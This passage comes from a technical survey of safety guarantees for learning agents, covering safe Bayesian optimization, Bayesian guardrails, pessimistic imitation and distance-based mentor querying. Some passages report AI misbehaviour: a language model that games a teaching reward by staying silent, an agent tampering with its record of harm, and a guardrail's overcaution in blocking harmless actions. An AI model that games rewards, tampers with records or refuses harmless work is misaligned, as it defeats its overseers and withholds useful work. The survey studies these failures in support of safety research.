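This does not work for every kernel. The Laplace kernel, exp(−r/ℓ), has a sharp peak, so two inputs only 0.01 length scales apart are 0.14 apart in the kernel's distance. Its space contains functions with no ordinary Lipschitz constant, such as |x|^0.6, which is infinitely steep at zero. Fiedler stresses that a kernel can be Lipschitz continuous even when some functions in its space are not.

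The kernel therefore determines whether the norm bound is the stronger assumption. The table shows which functions each assumption allows on a bounded interval if the designers may pick any finite L or B.

| Safety value | Lipschitz bound | Norm bound, squared-exponential kernel | Norm bound, Laplace kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell-shaped bump as wide as the kernel's own | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
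| Bell-shaped bump 0.7 times as wide | Allowed | Excluded | Allowed |
| Kink, such as \|x\| | Allowed | Excluded | Allowed |
| Infinitely steep point, such as \|x\|^0.6 | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed |
| Step | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

The squared-exponential kernel is strict because its space contains only infinitely differentiable functions, and not even all of those. A bump with the kernel's shape but 0.8 times its width has a norm of 1.1, while one less than about 0.71 times its width has an infinite norm. Safety values can easily have kinks. For example, a machine's safety margin might stay constant until a valve opens and then fall linearly. None of these assumptions allows a step, such as a cliff edge.

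In return, the agent learns more from each measurement. Suppose the kernel is squared-exponential with length scale 1, and B = 1, so L = 1 is a valid Lipschitz constant. If the agent measures two points 0.1 apart without noise and gets the same value at both, the Lipschitz bound determines the value at the midpoint to within ±0.05, and the norm bound determines it to within ±0.002. Halving the spacing halves the Lipschitz uncertainty and divides the norm-bound uncertainty by about four.

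Srinivas and colleagues make a similar comparison for long runs, measuring regret against the best option. If the agent knows only a Lipschitz constant, worst-case regret over T steps grows at least like T^((n+1)/(n+2)), an exponent of 0.67 in one dimension and 0.92 in ten. With a norm bound and the squared-exponential kernel, the exponent is 0.5 in any number of dimensions, but the regret bound also contains a factor of about (ln T)^(n+1). At a million steps this factor is about 190 in one dimension and 3.5 trillion in ten, so the smaller exponent does not guarantee lower regret at that horizon.

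### What implementations use instead

Fiedler and colleagues reviewed SafeOpt and its variants and found that, as far as they could tell, every implementation had replaced the valid band's factor in front of σ(x) with a heuristic, usually a constant of 2, 3 or 4. If the function has norm 10, the valid factor is more than 10, because B alone contributes that much, so the safety proof no longer holds with a constant of 2.

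To see whether this matters, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions of norm 10 on a line and drew 10,000 noisy data sets of 100 measurements from each. They computed the band with a factor of 2 and checked whether it contained the whole function. On average, it did not for 2,727 of a function's 10,000 data sets, but this number varied widely between functions, with a standard deviation of 3,882.

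This test may be harsher than it looks because, according to the description, the measurements came from inputs between 0 and 1, but the check covered inputs from −2 to 2. Far from the data, the heuristic band runs from −2 to 2, and a function of norm 10 can easily take values outside that range.

A failed band also does not always lead the agent to an unsafe option, so they ran SafeOpt itself. They ran it 10,000 times on each of 100 functions with norm 10, with 20 measurements per run. In the table of results, performance is the safety margin of the option that the agent considers best, as a share of the largest possible margin.

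| Method | Runs that never got started | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, constant factor of 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, valid formula, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, valid formula, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, valid formula, B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
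| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

With the correct B, the guarantee held in every run, although δ allowed a 1% chance of failure, but nearly a third of the runs never started. Doubling B as a precaution raises that share to more than two thirds, while setting B too low leads to violations.

The right B also depends on the kernel, because a function's norm under one kernel is a poor guide to its norm under another. In another test, the agent had the function's true norm but used a length scale four times too long, and violations returned. The paper reports violations in 12.57% of all runs and in 943 out of 10,000 (9.43%) for the worst function. The two figures cannot both be right, since an average cannot exceed the worst case, so this result supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

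Designers might hope to work B out from what they know about the system. Fiedler and colleagues went through the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that turns realistic knowledge into a numerical upper limit. Some describe the norm as a kind of energy that penalizes rapid oscillation, which helps intuition but does not produce a number. Others approximate the norm from the function's values at finitely many points, but they need exact values and generally give only lower limits, because the function may have a sharp feature between the points. (A later section covers attempts to estimate the norm from data.)

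Knowing the slope does not give an upper bound on the norm either. The Cauchy-Schwarz argument shows only that a steep slope requires a large norm. For example, if the safety value changes by 3 per meter somewhere and the length scale is 1 meter, B must be at least 3. But a function with a kink can have a slope of at most 1 everywhere and still have infinite norm.

### Safety from the Lipschitz constant alone

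Fiedler and colleagues therefore removed the norm from the safety rule. In their algorithm, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), the agent certifies an option x if

y − E − L · d ≥ h,

where y is the latest reading, E is the largest possible measurement error, d is the distance from the measured option to x, and h is the safety limit. The proof takes two lines. The true value at the measured option is at least y − E, and moving a distance d can lower it by at most L · d. If L and E are correct and the seed is safe, the agent never tries an unsafe option. This holds with certainty, not just with probability 1 − δ.

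The agent still computes a band, but only to decide which certified option to try next. Safety does not depend on the band, so designers can tune the factor freely, although a band that is too narrow can make the agent explore badly. In the experiments the factor was 2, the same heuristic value that caused violations in SafeOpt. LoSBO had no violations. It also had the best performance in the table, probably because the narrow band made it explore more aggressively.

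The comparison makes both algorithms look better than they would in practice, because the experimenters set L by evaluating the true function on a fine grid and adding 10%, which no designer can do with an unknown function. The zero in LoSBO's row therefore confirms the proof but does not show that designers can supply a correct L. All the functions in the table were one-dimensional. The paper also tests a variant called LoS-GP-UCB, which does not need the grid of options that SafeOpt and LoSBO use. Those tests include functions of two, six and ten dimensions, but compare the variant only with random search.

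LoSBO lacks SafeOpt's guarantee of finding a nearly optimal option among those it can reach safely. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it could fail to explore in some contrived cases, although they never saw this happen. LoSBO also needs a hard limit on measurement error. Normally distributed noise has no such limit, so a rare large error could lead LoSBO to certify an unsafe option as safe.

### Can designers defend these assumptions?

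SafeOpt with a heuristic band has worked well in several applications, including robot learning and tuning flight controllers. Fiedler and colleagues accept this, but conclude that such implementations behave cautiously without providing a hard guarantee. Cautious behavior may be enough when a crash means only one failed experiment.

Assuming that the function has *some* finite norm is often mild, because the spaces of many kernels contain functions arbitrarily close to any continuous function on a bounded range. Srinivas and colleagues add that an agent that does not know the bound B can start with a guess and double it when necessary. Like the doubling trick for an unknown horizon, this works for regret but not for safety, because the agent may not discover that its guess was too low until a violation occurs.

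A Lipschitz constant is easier to defend than a bound on the norm. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe argue that engineers can often derive one from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation, and that control engineers already use such constants routinely. For example, the braking car in the previous section needs v²/16 meters to stop from a speed of v meters per second, so at speeds up to 20 meters per second, each extra meter per second adds at most 2.5 meters to the stopping distance. An engineer can check this figure, and a critic can dispute it by pointing to worn tires or a wet road, but nobody can check a claim that the norm is below 10 in the same way.

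The proof also holds under a weaker assumption. Instead of L · d, LoSBO can subtract any known amount that starts at zero and rises continuously with distance. Subtracting d^0.6, for example, lets it handle the infinitely steep function in the table. It still can't handle a step function, because the amount subtracted would have to be large even at the smallest distance. The limit on measurement error can also differ between options, between steps of the algorithm, and between readings that are too high and too low.

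## Assuming the truth lies in the prior

LoSBO needs a Lipschitz constant, and SafeOpt also needs a bound on a norm. A Bayesian agent needs neither of these, nor a distance between inputs. It starts with a list of hypotheses about the world or its mentor, and its prior gives each one a starting weight. As evidence comes in, the agent uses Bayes' rule to shift weight toward the hypotheses that predicted it well. This approach assumes that one hypothesis on the list is exactly true and has a starting weight above zero.

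Under this assumption, the agent generalizes through its hypotheses. If all the plausible ones imply that ice makes roads slippery, what the agent learns on one icy road applies to another a thousand kilometers away.

### Why the truth keeps its weight

The agent does not know which hypothesis is true, so it cannot give the true one special protection. It doesn't need to, because evidence from the real world rarely counts heavily against the true hypothesis.

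Suppose a robot's wheels slip on 10% of its steps. Under one hypothesis the slip rate is 10%, and under the other it is 50%. Both start with a weight of 1/2. We can track the inverse of the true hypothesis's weight, which starts at 2.

- With probability 90% the wheels grip. The true hypothesis's weight rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 64%, and its inverse falls to 1.56.
- With probability 10% they slip. The weight falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 17%, and the inverse rises to 6.

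The average inverse after the step is 0.9 × 1.56 + 0.1 × 6 = 2, the same as before.

For any list of hypotheses, the inverse of the truth's weight is a supermartingale, meaning that its average after the next observation is at most its current value. Let w be the current weight of the truth and p(z) the probability it gives to an observation z, and let wⱼ and pⱼ(z) be the same for hypothesis j. After z, the inverse weight of the truth is Σⱼ wⱼpⱼ(z) / (w p(z)). Multiplying this by p(z) and summing over all z gives the average. The p(z) cancels, leaving 1/w times a sum of probabilities that is at most 1, so the average is at most 1/w.

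*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the reciprocal of the truth's posterior weight to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from. Like the gambler's wealth in the previous section, this price has at most a 1% chance of ever rising a hundredfold, because otherwise someone who bought the share and sold it after such a rise would make money on average. In general, with probability at least 1 − δ, the truth's weight never falls below δ times its initial value, however long the agent runs.

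### Acting only when the plausible hypotheses agree

Suppose the truth starts with a weight of 1/1000, and the designers accept a δ of 1%. The threshold is then 1 in 100,000. If the agent acts only when every hypothesis above the threshold implies the action is safe, it has at most a 1% chance of ever being misled. This agent resembles the error-free learner from the section on hypothesis classes, but it also works when the hypotheses give only probabilities, so a single observation seldom rules one out.

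If "safe" means no risk at all, the agent causes no catastrophe with probability at least 99%. If "safe" allows a small risk at each step, that risk still adds up over the run.

The designers also have to guess the initial weight of the truth. If that weight is really one in a million, the truth starts below the threshold and the agent may ignore it from the first step.

Several of the papers below use a relative threshold. They rank the hypotheses by weight and form a top set by keeping each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. The top set is never empty, and it includes every hypothesis with a weight of at least α because the combined weight is at most 1. If α is less than δ times the initial weight of the truth, the truth stays in the top set throughout with probability at least 1 − δ.

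### Pessimism about new events

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies this mechanism to an agent that pursues reward and can hand control to a mentor. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It ranks its models of the world by weight and keeps the top ones until they cover more than a share β of the total.
2. For each plan, it computes the expected reward in the worst of these worlds. It prefers the plan for which this figure is highest.
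3. It draws one model of the world and one of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and computes how well that mentor would do in that world. If the result beats its own worst-case figure by more than a random margin, the mentor acts instead. The mentor also acts if every plan has a worst-case figure of zero.

In the Heaven or Hell problem, each action leads to hell in one of the two worlds. With equal weights and β above one half, the worst case is zero for each action, so the agent asks.

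For any event that has never happened, the safety proof relies on a hypothetical world that matches the true one until the event happens and gives zero reward forever after. Both worlds make the same predictions until the event, so no evidence before then can change the ratio of their weights. If β is close enough to 1, the hypothetical world stays among those the agent considers. Causing the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or defers to the mentor.

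The chance that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most (1 − β)/(cw), where w is the initial weight of the true world and c is the twin's weight relative to it. If w and c are both 1/1000, β must be at least 0.99999999 for this bound to be 1% or less.

This result requires the list to contain both the true world and the twin. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every world that a program can simulate within certain limits on time and memory. A program must also be able to recognize the event within similar limits, but the designers don't need to know how to describe it. True rewards must always be above some positive minimum.

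The same argument discourages the agent from causing good events that have never happened, such as curing a disease for the first time. The mentor has to cause such an event first. If the agent still receives some reward, that rules out the twin.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position, and that its chance of asking goes to zero. It can even outperform a mentor who tosses a coin between an action worth 1 and one worth 1/2, because it learns to pick the better one more than half the time. But these results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes.

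### Delegating to an advisor who avoids traps

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) proves explicit rates for a much smaller problem, with finitely many states, actions and hypotheses. Each of the N hypotheses describes both the environment and the mentor, whom the paper calls an advisor. The advisor must be "ε-sane", meaning they never take an action that destroys long-term value and they take a long-run optimal action with probability above ε.

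The agent regularly draws a hypothesis at random, according to the weights, and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. It discards any hypothesis whose weight falls below a threshold η. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor would sometimes take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action cannot lead into a trap, because a sane advisor never enters one. Otherwise the agent delegates to the advisor.

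All N hypotheses start with equal weight, and the chance of ever discarding the true one is at most η(N − 1). With 1,000 hypotheses and η = 1/100,000, this is just under 1%, as in the example above.

The number of delegations is of order ln N/(ηε), because the agent's initial uncertainty is ln N and each delegation removes an amount of order ηε. If the advisor takes the best action 10% of the time, this comes to about seven million delegations for 1,000 hypotheses, ignoring constants. With 10 hypotheses and η at 1 in 1,000, it is about 23,000.

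Kosoy's agent learns to act almost optimally even if its advisor rarely does, whereas Plaut and colleagues' agent only approaches its mentor's performance. Kosoy's threshold also falls as the agent plans further ahead, so the agent's total chance of entering a trap goes to zero.

The rates are slow, though. With ten hypotheses, two actions, an ε of 10% and ordinary errors that lose about one step's reward, the regret bound (ignoring a constant) falls to 1% of the possible reward only when the agent plans more than five quadrillion steps ahead.

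### Imitating a demonstrator

An agent can also use its hypotheses to predict only the mentor. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) assumes that the policy of the mentor, or demonstrator, is on a finite or countable list. The environment can be anything and never resets.

For each action, the imitator takes the lowest probability that any policy in its top set gives it. It acts with these probabilities and asks the demonstrator with whatever probability is left. Suppose one policy in the set goes left 70% of the time and right 30%, and another goes each way 50% of the time. The imitator then goes left 50% of the time, goes right 30% and asks the demonstrator 20%. If any policy in the set gives an action zero probability, the imitator never takes that action on its own.

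The paper bounds the sum, over an infinite run, of the cubes of the asking probabilities. On average, this sum is at most

A · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12),

where A is the number of actions and w is the initial weight of the demonstrator's true policy. With two actions, a weight of 1/1000 and an α of 1 in 100,000, the bound is about 48 quintillion. An imitator that asked at every step for over a trillion years, at one step per second, would still satisfy it.

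The simulation went much better than the bound suggests. The imitator recommended restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency, using a list of about half a million policies that included the true one by construction. It asked about 487 times on average in some 12,300 requests, and no client left in any of the 20 runs.

Another theorem implies that events that are unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator, provided that the environment responds the same way whichever of them acts. But an event can still become more likely. In the example above, if the demonstrator goes right 30% of the time, the combined system does so 36% of the time: in 30% of cases the imitator goes right on its own, and in another 6% it asks and the demonstrator goes right. Such increases can multiply over a run. With the same numbers and a run of 1,000 steps, the theorem guarantees that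 an event's probability stays below 1% only if its probability under the demonstrator is less than about 1 in 10^730,000,000, so in practice it protects only against events that the demonstrator would never cause.

### Averaging over hypotheses is not enough

A more common kind of Bayesian imitator averages the hypotheses' predictions instead of taking the lowest. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, explain why such an imitator is dangerous when another system optimizes against it. Developers often train a language model for reward while penalizing it for departing from a base model that imitates people. If the base model does something with probability p, the penalty for doing it with certainty is ln(1/p). If the penalty can be as high as 10, the trained model can switch to behavior that the base model would show about once in 22,000 cases.

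In an unfamiliar situation, an averaging imitator can't rule out much, not even simple behavior that no person would show. The paper proves that an optimizer can wait for a simple event that has never happened and then switch to a policy with almost maximal reward. The penalty depends on the length of the shortest program that describes the event, the reward and one further number, not on how many human decisions the imitator has seen.

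In an experiment, a language model played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. With a budget of 20, it learned to say nothing, because the student then gave empty replies, which earned half the maximum reward. An automated judge rated the base model's teaching better in 89% of comparisons. The experiment does not test the whole theorem, because saying nothing is a simple policy for reasons unrelated to its high reward.

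Taking the lowest probability closes this loophole because, as long as the demonstrator's true policy is in the top set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. The penalty is therefore at least as strict as one measured against the demonstrator, and it is infinite for anything the demonstrator would never do.

### Bounding harm without a mentor

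Bengio and colleagues' 2024 method has no mentor. A guardrail checks each action an agent proposes and blocks it if its probability of harm exceeds a limit under any theory in the top set. If the true theory is on the list and α is small enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest of these probabilities is never below the true probability of harm, for any action at any step.

A simpler version considers every theory but multiplies each theory's estimate of harm by its current weight and divides by δ times the initial weight of the truth. With the usual numbers, this is the same as multiplying by 100,000. A theory with a weight of 0.1% and a 1% estimate of harm is then enough to bring the bound to 1, which would block everything.

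The top set can also help when an agent might tamper with the record of harm. A theory that predicts real harm and one that predicts only recorded harm fit the data equally well until the recording first fails, so a small enough α very probably keeps both in the set until then. If the theory that predicts real harm counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated ten-armed slot machine that exploded if a reward was too high. The agent had 1,024 candidate reward rules, including the true one. With a small α, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent caused few explosions but earned little reward. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At intermediate settings, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes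 worse.

Even a guardrail given the true rule allowed many explosions when the risk limit was 10% per step, because that risk adds up over an episode of up to 25 steps.

### A safe mentor and a mentor on the list

A mentor can be on the agent's list of hypotheses and still be reckless. The table separates the results that need a safe mentor from those that don't.

| Result | What it needs from the mentor |
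|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter: the agent is never the first to cause an event | Nothing |
| Cohen and Hutter: the agent matches the mentor's reward and asks ever more rarely | The mentor's policy is on the list |
| Cohen and Hutter: the catastrophe never happens at all | The mentor never causes it |
| Kosoy: almost optimal reward without traps | The mentor is on the list, never enters a trap and sometimes takes the best action |
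| Cohen and colleagues: the imitator comes to act like the demonstrator | The demonstrator's policy is on the list |
| Cohen and colleagues: the imitator avoids a catastrophe | The demonstrator's policy is on the list and never causes it |
| Bengio and colleagues: an upper limit on the probability of harm | No mentor |

The first three results and the last also assume that the prior includes the true world, and Kosoy's requires a single hypothesis that contains both the true world and the mentor. The imitator doesn't need a model of the world because it only has to predict the demonstrator.

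### Priors compared with distances

Plaut and colleagues' agent relies on local generalization and a simple policy class instead of a prior over worlds.

| | Truth in the prior | Local generalization with a mentor |
|---|---|---|
| What must be true | The true world or mentor has positive weight | The mentor's action stays almost as safe nearby, and the mentor's policy is in a known, simple class |
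| What the agent must compute | The weights of the hypotheses and what each plausible one implies | The distance to the nearest stored input with the same answer, and a default learner's prediction |
| What weakens the bound | A small initial weight for the truth | Many input dimensions or a large L |
| What happens if the assumption is slightly false | The plausible hypotheses can all be wrong about a danger | Each mistake can cost more, by the size of the violation |

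Plaut and colleagues point out that their method can handle an uncountable policy class, while the Bayesian results above need a finite or countable list. A smooth prior over a continuum of braking thresholds, for example, gives each threshold zero weight, including the true one.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) favors theories that fit the data and have short descriptions. If each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's initial weight, a 100-bit hypothesis starts at about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Each further bit in the true hypothesis's description multiplies the imitator's query bound by about 16, if α shrinks in proportion to the weight. The Bayesian bound therefore grows exponentially with the length of the true description, much as the distance-based bound does with the number of dimensions.

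Cohen and colleagues reply that the agent can begin with a period in which the demonstrator makes every decision. If each decision rules out half of the remaining weight, 90 decisions raise the weight of the truth from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to about 1/1000. But if each decision rules out only one unlikely hypothesis, the weight of the truth hardly increases.

The fatal interval from Theorem E.3 is a case of this kind. If the imitator gives each of the 31,600 sections an equal chance of being the special one and uses a small enough α, it asks in every unchecked section, because one plausible hypothesis requires action 1 there and all the others require action 0. It stays safe, but it asks about 15,800 times on average before it finds the special section, far above the theorem's limit of 1,000 queries. The Bayesian results are consistent with the theorem because their query bounds depend on the prior weight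 of the truth, and the theorem's adversary uses more sections as the horizon grows.

### When the truth is missing from the list

Small errors in the hypotheses can remove a correct warning. Suppose a robot gives equal weight to two hypotheses. Under the first, a sensor misreads 10% of the time and opening a certain valve is dangerous. Under the second, the sensor misreads 20% of the time and opening the valve is harmless. In fact, the sensor misreads 16% of the time and opening the valve is dangerous.

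The second hypothesis predicts the sensor readings more accurately. After 1,000 typical readings, the odds in its favor are about 157,000 to 1, and the probability of the first hypothesis has fallen below the threshold of 1 in 100,000. The robot now treats the valve as harmless, although it has learned nothing about the valve.

A violation of local generalization can do less harm. In the earlier example with 1,024 thresholds and at most 316 expected mistakes, suppose each mistake can be 0.01 percentage points worse than the assumption allows. This adds at most about 0.03 expected catastrophes. But if the violation is large, as at a cliff edge, a single mistake can be fatal. If the mentor's policy is outside the policy class, nothing limits the number of mistakes.

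One reply is to add more worlds to the list. If it combined every misreading rate with both possibilities for the valve, the sensor data could not remove the warning. Cohen and Hutter argue that the assumption becomes innocuous if the list contains every world a computer could simulate. Such a list is more likely to include the truth, but its weights are much harder to compute. Cohen and colleagues concede that a computational model will never match a real demonstrator exactly. They think it plausible, but do not prove, that an imitator would still be safe if the best approximation on its list is safe.

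### Computing the weights

Bayes' rule is easy to apply to a short list of worlds, but there is no practical way to apply it to all computable worlds. Cohen and Hutter present their agent as an ideal for others to approximate. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate the weights in advance, so that it can answer quickly at run time. They acknowledge that finding the top set is much harder than estimating the weights, and that an agent might learn to exploit errors in the estimates.

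An ensemble of separately trained models is an approximation that takes less compute. But if 100 hypotheses are drawn at random according to their weights, one with a weight of 1 in 100,000 has only about a 0.1% chance of being included, and it could be the one that predicts the catastrophe. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse ensembles without a strong argument that the ensemble covers every important possibility.

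Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, address a narrower worry about approximation. They consider a guardrail neural network that learns to estimate Bayesian probabilities and is never rewarded in training for the effects of its answers. They prove that the chance of training producing a dangerous network is at most the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous networks at any level of training error, and the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If the share is one in a billion and training multiplies it by at most 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. They argue that both numbers should be small but do not measure them.

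This guarantee covers networks that underestimate harm in a coordinated way, but not ordinary mistakes from too little data or computation. It also measures danger by the ideal Bayesian probabilities, so it does not help if those probabilities miss a real hazard.

### Agents that keep asking

A cautious agent might never become useful. For the imitator, the sum of the cubed asking probabilities is finite, so asking must become rare, but it need not stop. For example, an imitator that asks with probability 1/√t at step t satisfies such a bound and asks about 2,000 times in the first million steps and about 2,000,000 times in the first trillion.

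A guardrail without a mentor has a harder problem, because it can only block actions. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems. Some simple theories, such as the doomsday twin, fit any amount of data and still imply that a harmless action is harmful. Only taking the action can refute such a theory, but the guardrail blocks that action. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding a mentor who demonstrates harmless behavior.

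## Which distance makes nearby inputs equally safe

Local generalization and Lipschitz bounds both limit how much the risk can change between nearby inputs, so they depend on what counts as near. Plaut and colleagues illustrate this with spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry a similar risk of cancer if they match in features such as density and location. But if the risk jumps above 3 mm, local generalization may fail for an encoding (a way of turning the situation into numbers) that treats size as one ordinary coordinate. Plaut and colleagues respond that a more nuanced encoding would represent the two spots as dissimilar.

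For example, designers could add a coordinate that is 10 for spots above 3 mm and 0 for all others, which puts the two spots at least 10 units apart. Suppose a biopsy is always safe, and leaving a spot alone carries no risk if the spot is 3 mm or smaller and a 10% risk if it is larger. Local generalization then holds with L = 0.01.

These designers have to know about the jump. Plaut and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that the agent does not even need to know which encoding is suitable, as long as one exists.

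### An encoding that always exists

Requiring only that a suitable encoding exists rules nothing out, because we can add to any encoding one coordinate equal to C times the mentor's action, where the action is 0 or 1 and C is any positive number.

1. If the mentor takes the same action on two inputs, copying it from one to the other costs nothing.
2. If the mentor takes different actions, the new coordinate puts the inputs at least C apart. Copying the wrong action costs at most 1, because payoffs are probabilities.
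3. Local generalization therefore holds with L = 1/C for every risk function, and a large C makes L as small as we like.

This encoding even seems to solve the fatal interval of Theorem E.3. Let C be 2 and let the agent treat inputs within ε = 1.5 as familiar. The original inputs lie between 0 and 1, so two inputs with the same answer are at most 1 apart, and two with different answers are at least 2 apart. If the agent always proposes action 0, it never makes a mistake. It asks at the first step and again whenever an input lands in the special section, which happens about 32 times in a million steps.

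According to the theorem, an agent with so few queries almost certainly causes a catastrophe. The two results are compatible because this agent also received a million answers from the distance oracle, which don't count as queries. Computing the distance from a new input to a stored one requires already knowing what the mentor would do on the new input, so designers who could build such an oracle would not need the mentor.

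The assumption therefore amounts to requiring an oracle that can compute, without asking the mentor, a distance for which the inequality holds with a modest L. The value of L means little by itself, since measuring spots in micrometers instead of millimeters divides L by 1,000 and multiplies every distance by 1,000.

### Distances that are too fine or too coarse

Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro (2021), in *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning*, compare distances a learning agent might use. At one extreme, the identity metric puts any two different states at distance 1. Every bounded function is then Lipschitz, but nothing the agent learns about one state carries over to another. A mentored agent that used this distance with a small ε would be as safe as its mentor, and it would ask about every input it had not seen. At the other extreme, the trivial metric puts all states at distance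 0, so only constant functions are continuous. With that metric, one example of each action would make every input look familiar.

Counting shared features does not produce a neutral distance, because someone has to decide which features matter. For example, four X-rays form 16 possible groups, including the empty one. If membership in each group counts as a feature, any two of the X-rays share exactly four features, so all pairs are equally similar.

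One candidate is the bisimulation metric. It takes the action for which two states differ most and adds the difference in immediate reward to a discounted distance between the distributions of next states. The long-run value of each action under the best policy is then Lipschitz with constant 1 in this distance. But computing the distance requires the rewards and consequences of every action in every state, including the fatal ones, and an agent with that information would already know which actions are catastrophic.

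The lax bisimulation metric works well for judging whether two states are equally good to be in, but it can be dangerous for deciding when to copy a mentor's action, because it may match an action in one state with a different action in the other. Suppose a car has an obstacle ahead on its left, and in a second situation everything is mirrored. Swerving right in the first has the same effect as swerving left in the second, so the distance between them is zero. The two situations are equally good, but copying the mentor's action from one to the other causes a crash.

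Le Lan and colleagues found this weakness in tests on 100 random decision processes with 200 states each. They predicted values in unknown states by copying them from the nearest known state. The lax metric did best at predicting how good a state was, but it could not transfer the values of particular actions, which a mentored agent needs to do.

### Is unfamiliarity easier to detect?

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable encoding may be hard to construct, but they say the agent needs only its distance oracle. They think detecting unfamiliar inputs is difficult but more tractable than constructing the whole encoding.

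This has some merit. The algorithm checks only whether the distance exceeds ε, so the oracle can be wrong about most distances without harm. If it overstates a distance, the agent at worst asks an unnecessary question. A doctor can also notice that a scan looks odd without being able to write down coordinates for it.

But "unfamiliar" usually means rare, and in the X-ray example 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots are both common, so a detector of rare inputs would flag neither. The oracle has to detect that an input lies across a jump from the stored one, even when that input is common.

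Rarity also depends on the encoding. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) studies detectors that flag inputs with low probability density, meaning little probability per unit of volume. If designers stretch the scale around 3 mm by a factor of 100, the density there falls by a factor of 100, although the patients and their spots have not changed. A detector may then flag these spots in one encoding and pass them in the other, even if it computes the density exactly. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a reversible change of coordinates can produce almost any pattern of densities.

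They conclude that designers need to build in explicit prior knowledge. For example, a detector can use the ratio between the densities of normal inputs and anomalies. This ratio is the same in every encoding, but the designers have to guess how anomalies are distributed. The reply from Plaut and colleagues thus reduces the oracle's task, but someone still has to know which differences are dangerous.

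Distances learned from data do not reliably provide that knowledge. An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text, image or sound into a list of numbers so that a program can compare it with others. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested 13 such models on numerical details in text and found an average accuracy of 54%, where guessing would score 50%. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found that in 19 of 24 models, the similarity between numbers followed their written form more closely than their size. Such similarity scores are a poor basis for comparing doses of 3 mg, 3.1 mg and 31 mg.

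Negation causes similar trouble. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) reports that, in one model for audio and text, negating a concept changed the embedding only 12% as much as replacing the concept did. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined a model for images and text and found that "not" shifts the embedding in a fairly consistent direction, by 31% of its length. The information is there, but the similarity score fails to use it. An encoding can therefore contain the relevant difference while the distance computed from it remains misleading. (A later section covers detectors trained specifically to recognize unfamiliar inputs.)

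### A cliff edge in numbers

Suppose inputs lie between 0 and 1, and stopping is always safe. Continuing is safe up to some threshold, then its risk rises from 0 to 1 over the next 0.001. The mentor stops wherever continuing carries any risk. Just past the threshold, copying "continue" from a neighboring input can add risk equal to 1,000 times the distance between the two inputs, so L is 1,000.

If the agent makes 20 wrong proposals and the designers accept a total risk of 1%, then 20 × L × ε can be at most 0.01. With L = 1,000, ε can be at most 0.0000005. At that spacing, about 2 million stored inputs with the same answer fit between 0 and 1, and the agent may have to query each of them. With L = 1, ε could be as large as 0.0005, and only about 2,000 would fit.

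A realistic run would not need all 2 million, but the reduction is small because each stored answer makes a stretch of only one millionth familiar. If a million inputs arrive uniformly at random, the agent asks about at least 630,000 of them on average.

Extra dimensions require many more queries. The table shows how many cubes of side length ε fit into a cube of side length 1, which gives the rough scale of the number of queries.

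| Dimensions | L = 1 | L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2 million |
| 2 | 4 million | 4 trillion |
| 3 | 8 billion | 8 × 10^18 |
| 10 | 10^33 | 10^63 |

The cliff multiplies the number of queries by 1,000 for every dimension, even if only one coordinate affects the risk. Most of these queries are wasted because the risk is flat outside a strip covering 0.1% of the range.

Designers could stretch the strip to a width of 1, but only if they knew where it was. L would then fall to 1 and the whole range would only double in length, so about 4,000 stored answers for each action would replace the 2 million. In ten dimensions, stretching the one relevant coordinate would likewise only double the number of stored answers needed when L = 1.

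For a single cliff on a line, the agent may not need smoothness. If the inputs are independent draws from one distribution and the agent knows that the mentor follows one threshold, it can use the error-free learner from the section on hypothesis classes, which needs few queries however steep the cliff is. That guarantee does not extend to straight boundaries in two or more dimensions.

### Where cliffs arise, and when uncertainty smooths them

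A small change in input can cause a sudden jump in harm. A robot arm that passes 1 mm from a person's hand does no harm, but one that passes slightly closer hits the hand. A patient may tolerate a drug up to some dose and collapse at a slightly higher dose.

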